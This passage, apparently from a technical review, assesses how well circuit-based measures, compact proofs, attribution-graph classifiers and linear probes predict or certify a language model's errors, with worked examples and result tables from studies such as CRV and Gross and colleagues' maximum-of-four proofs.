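Comparing each component's output with the combined prediction from all its inputs would fix this for simple addition. But most transformers rescale the residual stream before each attention and MLP layer, so doubling the whole vector leaves a component's output almost unchanged. The input contributions predicted by the Jacobian therefore sum to roughly zero, and the residual is the component's entire output. Freezing the divisor used in rescaling, as attribution graphs do, removes this effect but leaves any error from treating a nonlinear component as linear.

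A component always outputs exactly what its weights compute from its inputs, whether the model's final answer is right or wrong. Even with a perfect correction, a score that measured only departures from that computation would therefore be zero on every prompt.

### Checking the emergence term

A chain of two components, each with one input, one output and a gain of 1, also has an overall gain of 1. With α = 1 and natural logarithms, the whole chain's effective information is ½ log 2, or 0.35, and the two components total 0.69. The difference is negative, so the emergence and the final score are both zero, although the chain passes on its input perfectly.

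Choosing other gains doesn't help. With α = 1, the emergence term is zero for every circuit without loops, provided that each component's Jacobian covers all its inputs within the circuit. The proof is short:

1. List the circuit's inputs, then add the components' outputs one at a time in the order the circuit computes them. Let M be the matrix that gives everything on the list as a linear function of the inputs.
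2. At the start, M is the identity matrix, so det(MᵀM) = 1.
3. Adding a component with Jacobian Jᵥ multiplies this determinant by at most det(I + JᵥᵀJᵥ).
4. At the end, MᵀM equals I + JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of the whole circuit, plus terms that cannot reduce the determinant.
5. So det(I + JᵀJ) is at most the product of the components' determinants. Taking logarithms and halving shows that EI(whole) is at most Σ EI(component).

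Krasnovsky suggests either setting α to 1 or adjusting it until the whole circuit's effective information falls within a target range. An α below 1 can produce a positive score, but the score then depends heavily on the value chosen. For a chain of two components that each have a gain of 2, the emergence is zero at α = 1 and about 0.30 at α = 0.1.

Krasnovsky recommends a very small α for ranking prompts. At such values, the emergence of a two-component chain in which both components have gain g approaches 1 − 2/g², which is 0.5 for a gain of 2 and 0.98 for a gain of 10. Chains that amplify small changes most therefore score highest, but this amplification could just as easily indicate fragility as health.

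The paper's toy example avoids these problems because its code doesn't compute the published formula. The example simulates six components in two branches, and the score falls as noise increases, as Krasnovsky predicted. But the code subtracts the effective information of the two branches, not of the individual components. Two identical branches that each have a gain of 1 have a combined gain of 2, so the code gives an emergence of 0.80 − 0.69, or 0.11, before normalising, while the published formula would give zero.

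The code itself also causes the score to decline. It adds random noise to the activations after computing them, so the recorded values no longer match what the components produced. This mismatch doesn't occur in an ordinary run of a language model, even when the model hallucinates. As the noise grows, the code also replaces some of one branch's weights with random ones, which makes the branches less alike and lowers the emergence. The simulation therefore shows that the score falls when someone corrupts the recorded activations and randomizes some of the weights, which is not how a trained model makes mistakes.

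### What a repaired score would need

Krasnovsky is right to look for a score that gives a new result for each prompt and to compare it with the model's output probabilities.

A better version would connect components that should carry the same information. In the IOI circuit, for example, duplicate-token heads and induction heads both signal where the repeated name first appeared, so a researcher could check on each prompt whether they indicate the same position. The researcher would have to learn the rule for translating one signal into the other from examples, since neither type of head computes the other's output. The researcher would also need to know how much the two signals normally differ, so that a circuit would not be judged incoherent just because it has many parts.

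Unless there is reason to think that a higher emergence term goes with more correct answers, it would be simpler to leave the term out. Agreement between groups of heads doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, because two groups can agree on the wrong name.

Grant and Wang use a sheaf in this more natural way. Its edges connect paraphrases, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "Paris is home to the Eiffel Tower", whose meaning a model should represent in the same way. They also ask whether the difference between two paraphrases stays consistent from one layer to the next. They follow a loop from a sentence to its paraphrase, on to the next layer, back to the original wording and down to the starting layer. The changes around the loop cancel if paraphrasing the sentence and then processing it gives the same result as processing it and then paraphrasing it. The harmonic mass is the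 share of the signal that doesn't cancel.

Grant and Wang compared harmonic mass with how well six models recalled facts after their activations were pushed in a random direction. Mistral-7B had a harmonic mass of 0.0001 and still recalled 39.4% of the facts, while Llama-2-7B had 0.079 and recalled 4.2%. The rank correlation between harmonic mass and fragility across the six models was 0.90. This is encouraging, but Grant and Wang acknowledge that they would need more than six models before using it for prediction. Harmonic mass also ranks whole models and doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

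### Turning a mechanism into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used their understanding of a small transformer's mechanism to prove that it must be right on at least a certain share of its inputs. Their result, published in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, concerns reliability in the ordinary sense.

Gross and colleagues trained a transformer to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The model has one attention layer with a single head and no MLP layers. They trained 151 versions from different random starts, which had an average accuracy of 99.92%.

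The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average, a number gets about 3.44 times as much attention as the number one below it. The hardest case is an input such as 50, 49, 49, 49. The 50 still gets about 53% of the attention, because 3.44 is more than the combined weight of the three 49s. Copying a number raises its logit by about 21.7 more than the others, so with this split of attention, the logit for 50 should be roughly 1.5 higher than the logit for 49. These figures are averages, so the calculation explains why the models usually succeed but doesn't prove that any of them always does.

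Gross and colleagues write a program that takes a model's actual weights and returns a number, and they prove that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights. Running the program on a particular model therefore gives a guaranteed lower bound on its accuracy. If the explanation the program is based on is wrong, the bound is lower but still valid.

The simplest such program runs the model on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and its result is exact. It requires no understanding of the model, but each extra number in the list multiplies the number of inputs by 64.

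### How understanding shortens the proof

The next program, which Gross and colleagues call the cubic proof, uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For the input 10, 50, 20, 30, the proof keeps the largest number, 50, and the last one, 30, which determines the head's query. It then checks simpler inputs that mix these with only one other number, such as 50, 10, 10, 30 and 50, 20, 20, 30. If the model is right on all the simpler inputs, it must be right on the original, because averaging over 10 and 20 together can't be worse than the worse of the two alone. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size rather than its fourth power.

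The proof counts an input as correct only if every simpler input passes. Some inputs fail this check even though the model gets them right, so the bound is lower than the true accuracy.

Shorter proofs treat numbers in groups. Numbers far below the maximum get almost no attention, so the program can assume that copying them has the worst possible effect and still often show that the model is right. It can also work out the worst case for different parts of the model separately, which saves time but can combine worst cases that never occur together.

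Suppose one part contributes 0 on input A and 10 on input B, while another contributes 10 on A and 0 on B. The total is 10 on both inputs, but adding the separate minimums gives 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this underestimate by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the minimums, which here gives the correct total of 10.

The table gives the average guaranteed accuracy across the 151 models and the approximate number of arithmetic operations, a measure of the proof's length.

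| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Shorter, moving the average first | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Shorter, with separate minimums | 34.9% | 2 million |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running the model on every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Cutting the operations by a further factor of 16 lowers the bound by another 25 points. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds.

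The bound also depends on how well the explanation fits the particular model. Several of the shorter proofs treat attention as depending on a single property, the size of the number attended to. This was closer to true for some of the 151 models than for others, and the models it fit better tended to get higher bounds from proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations (2025)* therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations on both accuracy and simplicity.

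These results support the case for circuit analysis, although the guarantee came from the proof, not from naming the circuit. The approach also needs an exact definition of a right answer. That is easy to give when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but there is no formula for whether someone plays a particular sport.

Testing a random sample is often more practical. If a model made eight mistakes on 10,000 random inputs, we could be 95% confident that its accuracy was between about 99.84% and 99.97%. This range is tighter than the cubic bound and requires no knowledge of the mechanism. But the proof has no sampling error because it covers every input in the defined set, which matters most when rare failures have serious consequences.

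### When the explanation is incomplete

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the idea to networks whose mechanism researchers disagreed about. They trained 100 small networks to combine permutations of five objects, which are the 120 ways to reorder them. Given two permutations, each network has to output the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

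The program first builds an idealised network that follows the proposed explanation exactly. For each pair of inputs, it then compares the right answer's lead in the idealised network with the most that the real network's differences could reduce that lead. If the lead is 10 and the differences can reduce it by at most 8, the real network must also be right. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of pairs for which this proof succeeds. The program certifies individual answers as well as an overall rate, but an answer it can't certify may still be correct.

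All 100 networks were 100% accurate. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to test every pair, but for roughly half the guarantee was close to zero. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that many of those networks departed from the explanation, for example by lacking some of the neurons it requires. A low bound therefore reflected gaps in the researchers' understanding rather than faults in the networks.

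An earlier explanation of the same task gave an accuracy bound of 0% for every network. Its proponents had tested it by intervening on networks, and the results didn't contradict it. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network where that explanation could not be right, and the effects were in the same direction. In this case, a proof showed that the explanation was incomplete when interventions had not. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues caution that a poor bound is weak evidence against an explanation, because a cleverer proof might derive a better bound from it.

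### Extending the proofs to larger models

The maximum-of-four models have no MLP layers, which are harder to compress into a short description. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a 512-neuron MLP layer in a transformer that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 59. Earlier work had described the MLP's inputs and outputs but had not explained how it computes the outputs from the inputs.

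They found that the layer approximates an integral, the area under a curve:

**∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))**

The integral runs over a full circle, from −π to π. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, a and b are the numbers to add, c is a possible answer, and k is one of a few frequencies the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the integral. Estimating the error of such an approximation is a standard problem, so Yip and colleagues could bound it without running the layer on every pair of numbers. Their bound limits the error in the layer's output but does not guarantee the whole model's accuracy.

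For larger models, the main obstacle is that small errors accumulate. Every explanation leaves out some weak effects that look like noise. In a real network these mostly cancel, but a proof has to cover the worst case unless someone can show why they cancel. If each of ten steps could double an error but usually leaves it unchanged, the worst case is still 1,024 times the original error. Even in their one-layer models, Gross and colleagues found that simplifying three matrices separately made the worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors fail to build up, and suggest that researchers may have to accept estimates for typical cases instead of guarantees.

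Someone also has to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features (2026)* proposes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that reconstructs activations at many layers from one set of features. In principle, a single procedure could turn any model's crosscoder into a proof. The error bound at each layer is the previous layer's bound multiplied by the most the current layer can amplify a difference, plus the current layer's own error. If each layer can triple a difference and adds an error of 1, the bound grows from 1 to 4, 13 and then 40 over four layers.

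The paper mainly studies a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. The procedure gives a useful bound for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. Much of the error arises because several features act on a neuron at once, so the researchers trained a crosscoder to concentrate each neuron's input in one feature. With this crosscoder, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full set of features recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. This makes proofs easier to build, but the paper still describes the method as impractical for large models.

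In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a narrower guarantee, which covers one input and small, bounded changes around it. They calculate what an attention head can do within that range. They can certify, for example, that the positions receiving the most attention stay the same, or that a head keeps a minimum share of its attention on the relevant evidence. This is closer to Krasnovsky's question of whether a mechanism is working on the present input. But a head can attend steadily to the wrong word, so the certificate doesn't show that the answer is right.

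## Experiments that predict errors from circuits

Researchers can collect right and wrong outputs from an ordinary model, compute a measure from its internals for each one, and check whether the measure separates the two groups. This approach is more direct than proving a bound on accuracy. Two teams have applied it using attribution graphs, one to steps of mathematical reasoning and the other to answers based on retrieved documents. Other researchers have tested whole tasks to see whether accuracy falls when a model's circuit changes from one kind of input to another.

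### Checking each step of a model's reasoning

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to solve problems by chain of thought, which means writing out its reasoning step by step. They then tried to tell from the model's internals which steps were wrong. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), has four stages:

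1. Train a transcoder for each MLP layer and put it in the layer's place. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at once.
2. For each reasoning step, build and prune an attribution graph at the step's last token.
3. Reduce the graph to a fixed list of statistics.
4. Give the list to a gradient-boosted classifier, which combines many small decision trees and returns a score for how likely the step is to be wrong.

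The statistics are of three kinds. Global statistics include the number of active features, the probability of the top token and the entropy of the output. Node statistics describe how active and influential the features are and which layers they are in. Topological statistics describe the graph's shape, such as how densely connected it is and how short the paths are from the prompt to the output.

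These statistics don't record what a feature represents, so the classifier could not distinguish an addition graph from a multiplication graph of the same shape. Zhao and colleagues expected any arithmetic circuit to leave traces in the graph, and did not identify one first.

The researchers used three tasks: arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, Boolean expressions such as "(True and False) or True", and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. A larger Llama model judged whether each step was correct. For the arithmetic and Boolean tasks, a program also checked the steps, and the researchers kept only those on which the two agreed.

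The table compares CRV with the best of ten other scores on each task. AUROC is the percentage chance that a score ranks a random wrong step above a random correct one, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The last column gives the share of correct steps that CRV flags when set to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

| Task | Wrong steps in the data | AUROC, best other score | AUROC, CRV | Correct steps flagged |
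|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 58.81 | 75.87 | 79.17% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 76.45 | 92.47 | 37.09% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 62.55 | 70.17 | 79.61% |

The other scores included the output's probability, its entropy, and probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's activations. The probes scored 52 to 57 on every task.

The arithmetic result is good evidence that attribution graphs contain information about errors that these other scores miss. Little of that information can come from the output's probability and entropy, because CRV still scored 89.62 on arithmetic without the global statistics, which include both. Removing the node statistics lowered the score most, to 88.31, and removing the topological ones lowered it least, to 90.89. On this task, the strength and location of the active features therefore mattered more than the graph's shape, although Zhao and colleagues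 describe the patterns as "structural fingerprints".

### From a score to a warning

A classifier with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful, because correct steps greatly outnumber wrong ones. In the GSM8K data, 6.6% of steps are wrong, or about 66 in every 1,000. If the classifier were set to catch 95% of errors, it would catch about 63 of them but also flag 79.61% of the correct steps, or about 744. Only about 8% of the flagged steps would be wrong, hardly more than the 6.6% that someone would find by checking steps at random.

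The classifier looks more useful for deciding which steps to leave unchecked. In the invented set, it would leave 189 steps unflagged, and only 5 of those (2.6%) would be wrong. This fits a plot of the statistics in which the wrong steps lay among correct ones, while some correct steps lay in a region with no errors.

Letting CRV miss more errors also makes its flags more accurate. Averaged over all detection levels, 14.3% of the GSM8K steps it flagged were wrong, compared with about 6.5% for random flagging. On arithmetic, the figures were 28.9% and 1.2%.

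CRV therefore works best on arithmetic, where it is least needed because a short program can check each step. Zhao and colleagues used such a program to help label their data. GSM8K steps are written in ordinary language, which a program can't always check, and on those steps CRV beat the best other score by less than eight points. The choice of classifier may explain part of this weaker result, since a plain logistic regression on the same statistics scored 73.8 on GSM8K.

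The amount of compute CRV needs is another obstacle. It requires training transcoders, which took 32 H200 chips in this case, and then building a graph for every step. Zhao and colleagues say this takes orders of magnitude more compute than methods based on outputs or activations. They present CRV as a scientific instrument, not a practical verifier.

### What the classifier learned

If CRV had found a general sign of faulty reasoning, a classifier trained on one task should work on another. The next table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test task.

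| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |

Of the six classifiers tested on a task they had not seen, only the one trained on arithmetic and tested on Boolean expressions beat the best method that did not use graphs. Two did worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks restored most of the performance, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error, but it needs examples of each. For a new task, someone would first have to collect and label the model's mistakes, and the arithmetic data contained about 1,900 wrong steps.

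Those 1,900 are also a selected group. The published accuracies imply that the model gave a wrong final answer to about 9,250 of the 40,000 arithmetic problems, and each of those solutions should contain at least one wrong step. Requiring the judge and the program to agree must therefore have removed most of these errors. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this rule tends to remove ambiguous errors, so the high arithmetic score may apply mainly to clear ones.

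They also discarded every step after a solution's first mistake, because it is unclear how to label a correct calculation that starts from a wrong number. This made the labels cleaner, but a monitor in ordinary use would have to handle those later steps too.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues built the graphs at the end of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step being classified. On arithmetic, the AUROC fell from 92.47 to 85.95, which suggests that some of the signal comes from the finished step. On GSM8K, it was 70.32 before the step and 70.17 after it, so much of the classifier's signal there may reflect how hard the step is rather than faulty computation.

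Difficulty can't fully explain CRV's advantage on arithmetic, which held when the researchers compared only problems with the same number of operators. Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same step would be a stricter test.

### Correcting an answer by changing one feature

Zhao and colleagues also tried to use the graphs to repair mistakes. When asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the other 7. CRV flagged the multiplication step. The most important statistics pointed to an unusually active feature in the late layers, and the graph contained such a feature in the last layer, strongly associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero and ran the step again, the model added 14 and 7 to get 21, then reached the correct answer, 147.

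In a second case, the model treated the leading minus sign in −(5 + (4 × 9)) as subtraction, computed −1 − 41, and answered −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature made it multiply 41 by −1 instead and give the correct answer, −41.

These repairs show that the features can affect whether the model takes the right step. They are weaker evidence that the classifier's statistics measure the cause of errors, because a person had to work out what each feature did and which way to change it. Suppressing multiplication helps a model that is about to multiply too early, but would presumably harm one that is right to multiply. Two chosen examples don't provide a success rate, and Zhao and colleagues call the first a proof of concept, not a general solution.

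### Answers based on retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds documents related to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. The model may still answer wrongly even when the documents contain the answer. Guo, Lin and colleagues (*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, 2026) studied such failures in Llama 3 8B Instruct, using three sets of questions that require facts from several passages. For each set, they built attribution graphs for 500 answers that a Gemini model judged right and 500 that it judged wrong. They added up the influences between features so that each edge ran from one token to another.

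The graphs for right answers had longer chains of influence and more connections, and depended less on a single hub. Right answers also involved more activity in the middle layers, while wrong ones relied more on the early layers. Qwen-3 8B showed similar differences. The patterns were the same for all three sets of questions, but this need not conflict with CRV's poor transfer, because the sets all test the same skill. A longer answer also adds tokens to the graph, which can change most of these statistics, so comparing right and wrong answers of equal length would be more convincing.

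Guo and colleagues then trained a neural network to classify the graphs. For each set of questions, they used half of the answers to develop it and the other half to test it. On average, it improved accuracy by 11.53% over asking the model itself whether its answer was correct. The graphs therefore contain a usable signal, but the comparison favours the network because only the network was trained on labelled answers.

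The test sets also contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, which is unlikely in practice. If a system gave 900 correct answers and 100 incorrect ones, a detector that classified 70% of each correctly would catch 70 errors and raise 270 false alarms.

To study the cause of the failures, Guo and colleagues used 667 questions with a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages. In the early layers, more of the influence ran between the words of the question when the model answered correctly, and more ran from the question to parts of the answer that matched the documents when it answered incorrectly. They interpret the second pattern as a sign that the model relied on passages resembling the question before working out what the question asked.

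They tested this by changing the attention weights while the model answered. In the early layers, they multiplied attention within the question by 1.5 and halved attention to the documents. In later layers, they multiplied attention between the question and the model's own words by 1.5. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, about 34 more correct answers. On a question about which character a singer plays in the film *Country Strong*, the model had answered with the singer's name, Tim McGraw. After the change, it gave the character's name, James Canter.

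This is a larger test than the two arithmetic repairs, but Guo and colleagues appear to have used the same 667 questions to find the pattern and to test the remedy. Testing it on new questions, alongside a control that altered attention in some other way, would show whether the remedy works for the reason they give. The remedy also applies to every question, so it can make the model more accurate without identifying which answers are wrong.

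### Input consistency

A score for a whole task might need fewer labelled errors. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) starts from the idea that a model that has learned a general procedure should use it on every version of a task. If it has instead learned a separate procedure for each input length, it will eventually receive an input whose length it has no procedure for. Sun calls input consistency "circuit stability".

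Sun does not decide which edges belong to the circuit. He gives every edge e a score,

**c(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(model)]**

where L is a measure of performance against the correct answer. The full set of scores is a "soft circuit". To compare two subtasks, he ranks the edges by their scores on each and calculates the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If four edges rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on one subtask and 2, 1, 3, 4 on another, the correlation is 0.8.

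A model is stable on a task if the average correlation between randomly chosen subtasks exceeds a threshold under every division of the task that the researcher considers.

Sun's first case is addition in Gemma-2-2B. He made 64 subtasks, one for each pair of number lengths from one to eight digits, and grouped those whose circuits had a correlation of at least 0.6, which produced roughly five groups. One group contained problems with a longer first number and another contained those with a longer second number, although the order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum.

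The model's accuracy varied in a similar way. It tended to be higher when the first number was longer, and swapping the lengths sometimes changed it by more than 20%. Accuracy also fell steeply between some neighbouring subtasks in different groups, such as adding two six-digit numbers and adding a six-digit number to a seven-digit one, but declined smoothly within a group. The groups depend on the threshold, however, since all 64 subtasks form one group at 0.4. Changes in the circuit and changes in accuracy tend to occur between the same subtasks, but Sun measured both on the same set, so the comparison doesn't predict accuracy on new subtasks.

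The Boolean case shows that a low correlation isn't enough to predict errors. Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only "not", "True" and "False" never changes its value. Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, still used significantly different circuits with and without parentheses, and its performance fell by 40% when Sun added them. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the value. The circuits differed there too, but performance held steady. Sun relies on the rules of logic to count the difference as a fault in the first case and as appropriate in the second, because the correlations alone don't show which expressions the model gets wrong.

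In the third case, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judge whether statements about sport are plausible. For example, "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown" is implausible because Cazorla is a soccer player. With chain-of-thought prompting, both models were more accurate and their circuits were significantly more consistent.

But Sun had no natural way to divide this task, so he split the questions at random into five parts. The parts contain the same kinds of question, so their circuits differ because of sampling. As he notes, comparing these circuits measures something closer to the variance of the circuit estimate. The comparison is more like the bootstrap test by Méloux and colleagues than a test of whether the model handles different inputs in the same way.

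Sampling noise may affect the other cases too, since repeated searches by Bayat Makou and colleagues gave different circuits even for one type of input. Sun's measure also treats circuits with different edges as different even if they perform the same computation. He defends this by arguing that a model with duplicate mechanisms is more complex and should therefore generalise less well, a reasonable hypothesis that the three cases don't test.

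### Circuits that change with the images

Researchers have developed similar measures for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. A model trained on photographs may fail on sketches, and its owner may have no labels for the new images. *Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Circuit Shift Score for monitoring a model in this situation. The score measures the distance between the model's circuit on familiar images and its circuit on new ones, and a larger shift is meant to indicate lower accuracy.

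They define the distance in several ways. One version keeps the strongest edges in each circuit and subtracts the Jaccard index of the two sets from 1, so a larger distance means less overlap. Other versions compare the scores or rankings of all the edges, as Sun does.

*Inside-Out* tests one model for each of four datasets. The new images include art, cartoons and photographs for a model trained on sketches; tissue slides from other hospitals; and ordinary pictures with added blur, snow or frost. Across these tasks, the score's correlation with accuracy was 34.1% better on average than that of existing measures that need no labels.

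A correlation is enough to rank the shifts from mild to severe, but raising an alarm also requires a threshold. To set one, the researchers made a separate calibration set by adding noise, fog and artistic effects to images. The threshold can be trusted only if real changes affect the circuit in roughly the same way as these artificial ones. The score describes a whole set of images, so it can't identify which of them the model misclassified.

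Peng and colleagues have a second measure, Dependency Depth Bias, for choosing between models before deployment. Their results also include a much simpler predictor, the model's accuracy on familiar images. In twelve tests with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the median rank correlation with accuracy on new images was 0.89 for one version of their measure and 0.88 for accuracy on familiar images. The circuit measure therefore added little for choosing the best model. It helped more in predicting how much the models' accuracy differed, explaining a median of 86% of the variation, compared with 74% for accuracy on familiar images.

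Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, also rank models by how well they will cope with new kinds of image. They find a circuit for each class of object in each domain, such as dogs in photographs and dogs in sketches. Their Circuit Alignment Score is

**average similarity for the same class − average similarity for different classes**

with both averages taken across domains. If circuits for the same class have an average similarity of 0.8 and circuits for different classes have 0.2, the score is 0.6. Across 48 models, its rank correlation with accuracy on an unfamiliar domain was 0.88, compared with 0.58 for the best of three standard ways of comparing activations.

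Banerjee and colleagues prove that a ranking of models based on a sample of domains becomes more dependable as the sample grows. If one model's true score exceeds another's by m, and the difference has variance σ² across domains, the chance of ranking them in the wrong order after sampling M domains is at most σ²/(M·m²). This proof concerns how precisely researchers can estimate the score. Banerjee and colleagues assume that a more accurate model will have a higher score, which they support with experiments but do not prove.

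In *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi prove a link between circuit modularity and performance. Their index uses activation patching to measure how consistently a model's internal representations respond when one part of the input changes. A higher index gives a tighter limit on how much worse the model can do on new combinations of familiar parts than on familiar combinations. The limit covers only this additional loss, so someone still has to measure how often the model is wrong on familiar combinations.

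### Comparing the measures

| Measure | What it uses | Labels | Applies to | Evidence of transfer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRV (Zhao and colleagues) | Statistics of an attribution graph | Right and wrong steps, for training | One reasoning step | Poor between tasks | Transcoders and a graph for every step |
| Retrieval detector (Guo and colleagues) | Connections in a graph of tokens | Right and wrong answers, for training | One answer | Separate training for each question set | Transcoders and a graph for every answer |
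| Input consistency (Sun) | Agreement between edge rankings | Correct answers, to score the edges | A task | Three tasks, with thresholds or subtasks chosen for each | Edge scores for every subtask |
| Circuit Shift Score (Peng and colleagues) | Distance between circuits on familiar and new images | None for the new images | A set of images | Four datasets, one model each | A circuit for every new set |
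| Circuit Alignment Score (Banerjee and colleagues) | Similarity of circuits within and between classes | Classes of the familiar images | A model | Three image benchmarks | A circuit for every class and domain |

A warning about a particular answer requires a separate result for each output. Only CRV and the retrieval detector provide this, and both needed hundreds of labelled mistakes for training. The measures that need no labelled mistakes describe a whole task, set of images or model, so they can't identify which output is wrong.

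These experiments support defenders of circuit analysis in one respect, because they show that a model's circuits contain information about its errors, and in arithmetic a substantial amount. But the graphs alone did not predict errors. Zhao and colleagues had to train a classifier on known errors and test it on others, Sun had to decide which differences between circuits mattered, and Peng and colleagues had to calibrate a threshold. None of the scores required anyone to have named the components. Knowing what a component did helped with the arithmetic repairs, where the researchers had to recognise a multiplication feature, but only after the classifier had flagged the step.

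## Measures that do not use circuits, and what developers rely on

CRV and the retrieval detector both start from an attribution graph, which takes a lot of computation to build. If a simpler calculation on the model's activations predicts errors just as well, a health metric doesn't need a circuit. The simplest candidate is a linear probe.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results:

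**score = w·h + b**

Here h is usually the residual stream at one layer and token position. Suppose h is (2, −1), the weights w are (0.5, 1) and b is 0.2. The score is 0.2, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 55%. To train the probe, researchers collect activations from answers they know to be right or wrong and adjust w and b until the scores separate the two groups. Running the trained probe takes a few thousand multiplications and does not require a transcoder or graph.

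*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trains such a probe on the vector at the last token of a programming prompt. On new tasks, the probe predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass its tests with an average AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. Since the model has not yet written any code, the probe cannot be detecting mistakes in it and may mainly measure how hard the task is for the model.

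*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examines the role of question difficulty. When the test compared answers to different questions, hidden states from early in the model's reasoning added little to a baseline that included difficulty. They could still separate two answers to the same question, so they contain some information beyond difficulty.

Probes also miss some kinds of error more than others. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses a small transformer as the probe, because a linear classifier did worse on the same activations. The probe failed to detect "capability gaps" (presumably problems beyond the model's ability) more often than near misses.

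### Controlling for confidence

A probe can also score well by recovering the model's confidence from its activations. Anyone who can see the output probabilities already has that information, so such a probe would add nothing for them.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of a probe's signal is of this kind. He used Wikipedia text, measured error by the log loss on each token, and controlled for the probability of the model's top token and for the activation norm, which is the length of the activation vector.

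The control works through partial correlation. With one control, the formula is

**partial correlation = (r₁ − r₂r₃) / √[(1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²)]**

where r₁ is the correlation between the probe's score and the loss, r₂ is the correlation between the score and the model's uncertainty, and r₃ is the correlation between the loss and that uncertainty. If these are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the partial correlation is only 0.14. Most of the apparent signal came from uncertainty.

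In GPT-2 small, controlling for confidence and the norm reduced the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289. Controlling for the norm made no difference once Carmichael had controlled for confidence. Across 14 models in six families, the two controls removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation, ranging from 43.8% to 75.8%.

The output still explained some of the remaining correlation. In GPT-2 small, the correlation fell to 0.211 after also controlling for output entropy. When Carmichael instead controlled for the predictions of a small network trained to predict the loss from the final layer, it fell to about 0.10. A probe on 24,576 sparse autoencoder features did slightly worse than one on the raw activations, so the learned features gave no advantage here.

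Any internal score, including one computed from a circuit, needs to be compared with the model's confidence. Suppose a coherence score and confidence each have an AUROC of 0.80. They might contain the same information, in which case the circuit adds nothing, or different information that would raise the AUROC to 0.88 when combined. The two separate AUROCs don't show which is true. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) made this comparison for six code-writing diffusion models, which refine a whole passage over several steps. Linear probes found information about correctness in all six, but did not consistently outperform confidence.

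Carmichael also tested whether his probes could catch errors that confidence misses. He applied them to three sets of questions on three chat models and flagged the 20% of questions that each measure rated worst. In seven of the nine tests, the probe alone caught 10.9 to 13.4% of the errors.

Random flags would also catch some of the errors that confidence misses, so the probe's contribution is smaller than it appears. On medical questions, Qwen 2.5 7B was wrong 40% of the time, so flagging the least confident 20% of answers could catch at most half of the errors. Flagging 20% at random would catch a fifth of the rest, or at least 10% of all errors, compared with 13.4% for the probe. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probes barely detected confident falsehoods, with AUROCs between 0.499 and 0.568.

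The signal that remains after the controls also varies between models. It was 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 3B but 0.091 in Llama 3.2 3B. Among eight sizes of Pythia, the two with 24 layers and 16 heads scored about 0.105, while the others scored between 0.21 and 0.38. A version of the larger one trained on deduplicated data scored 0.100.

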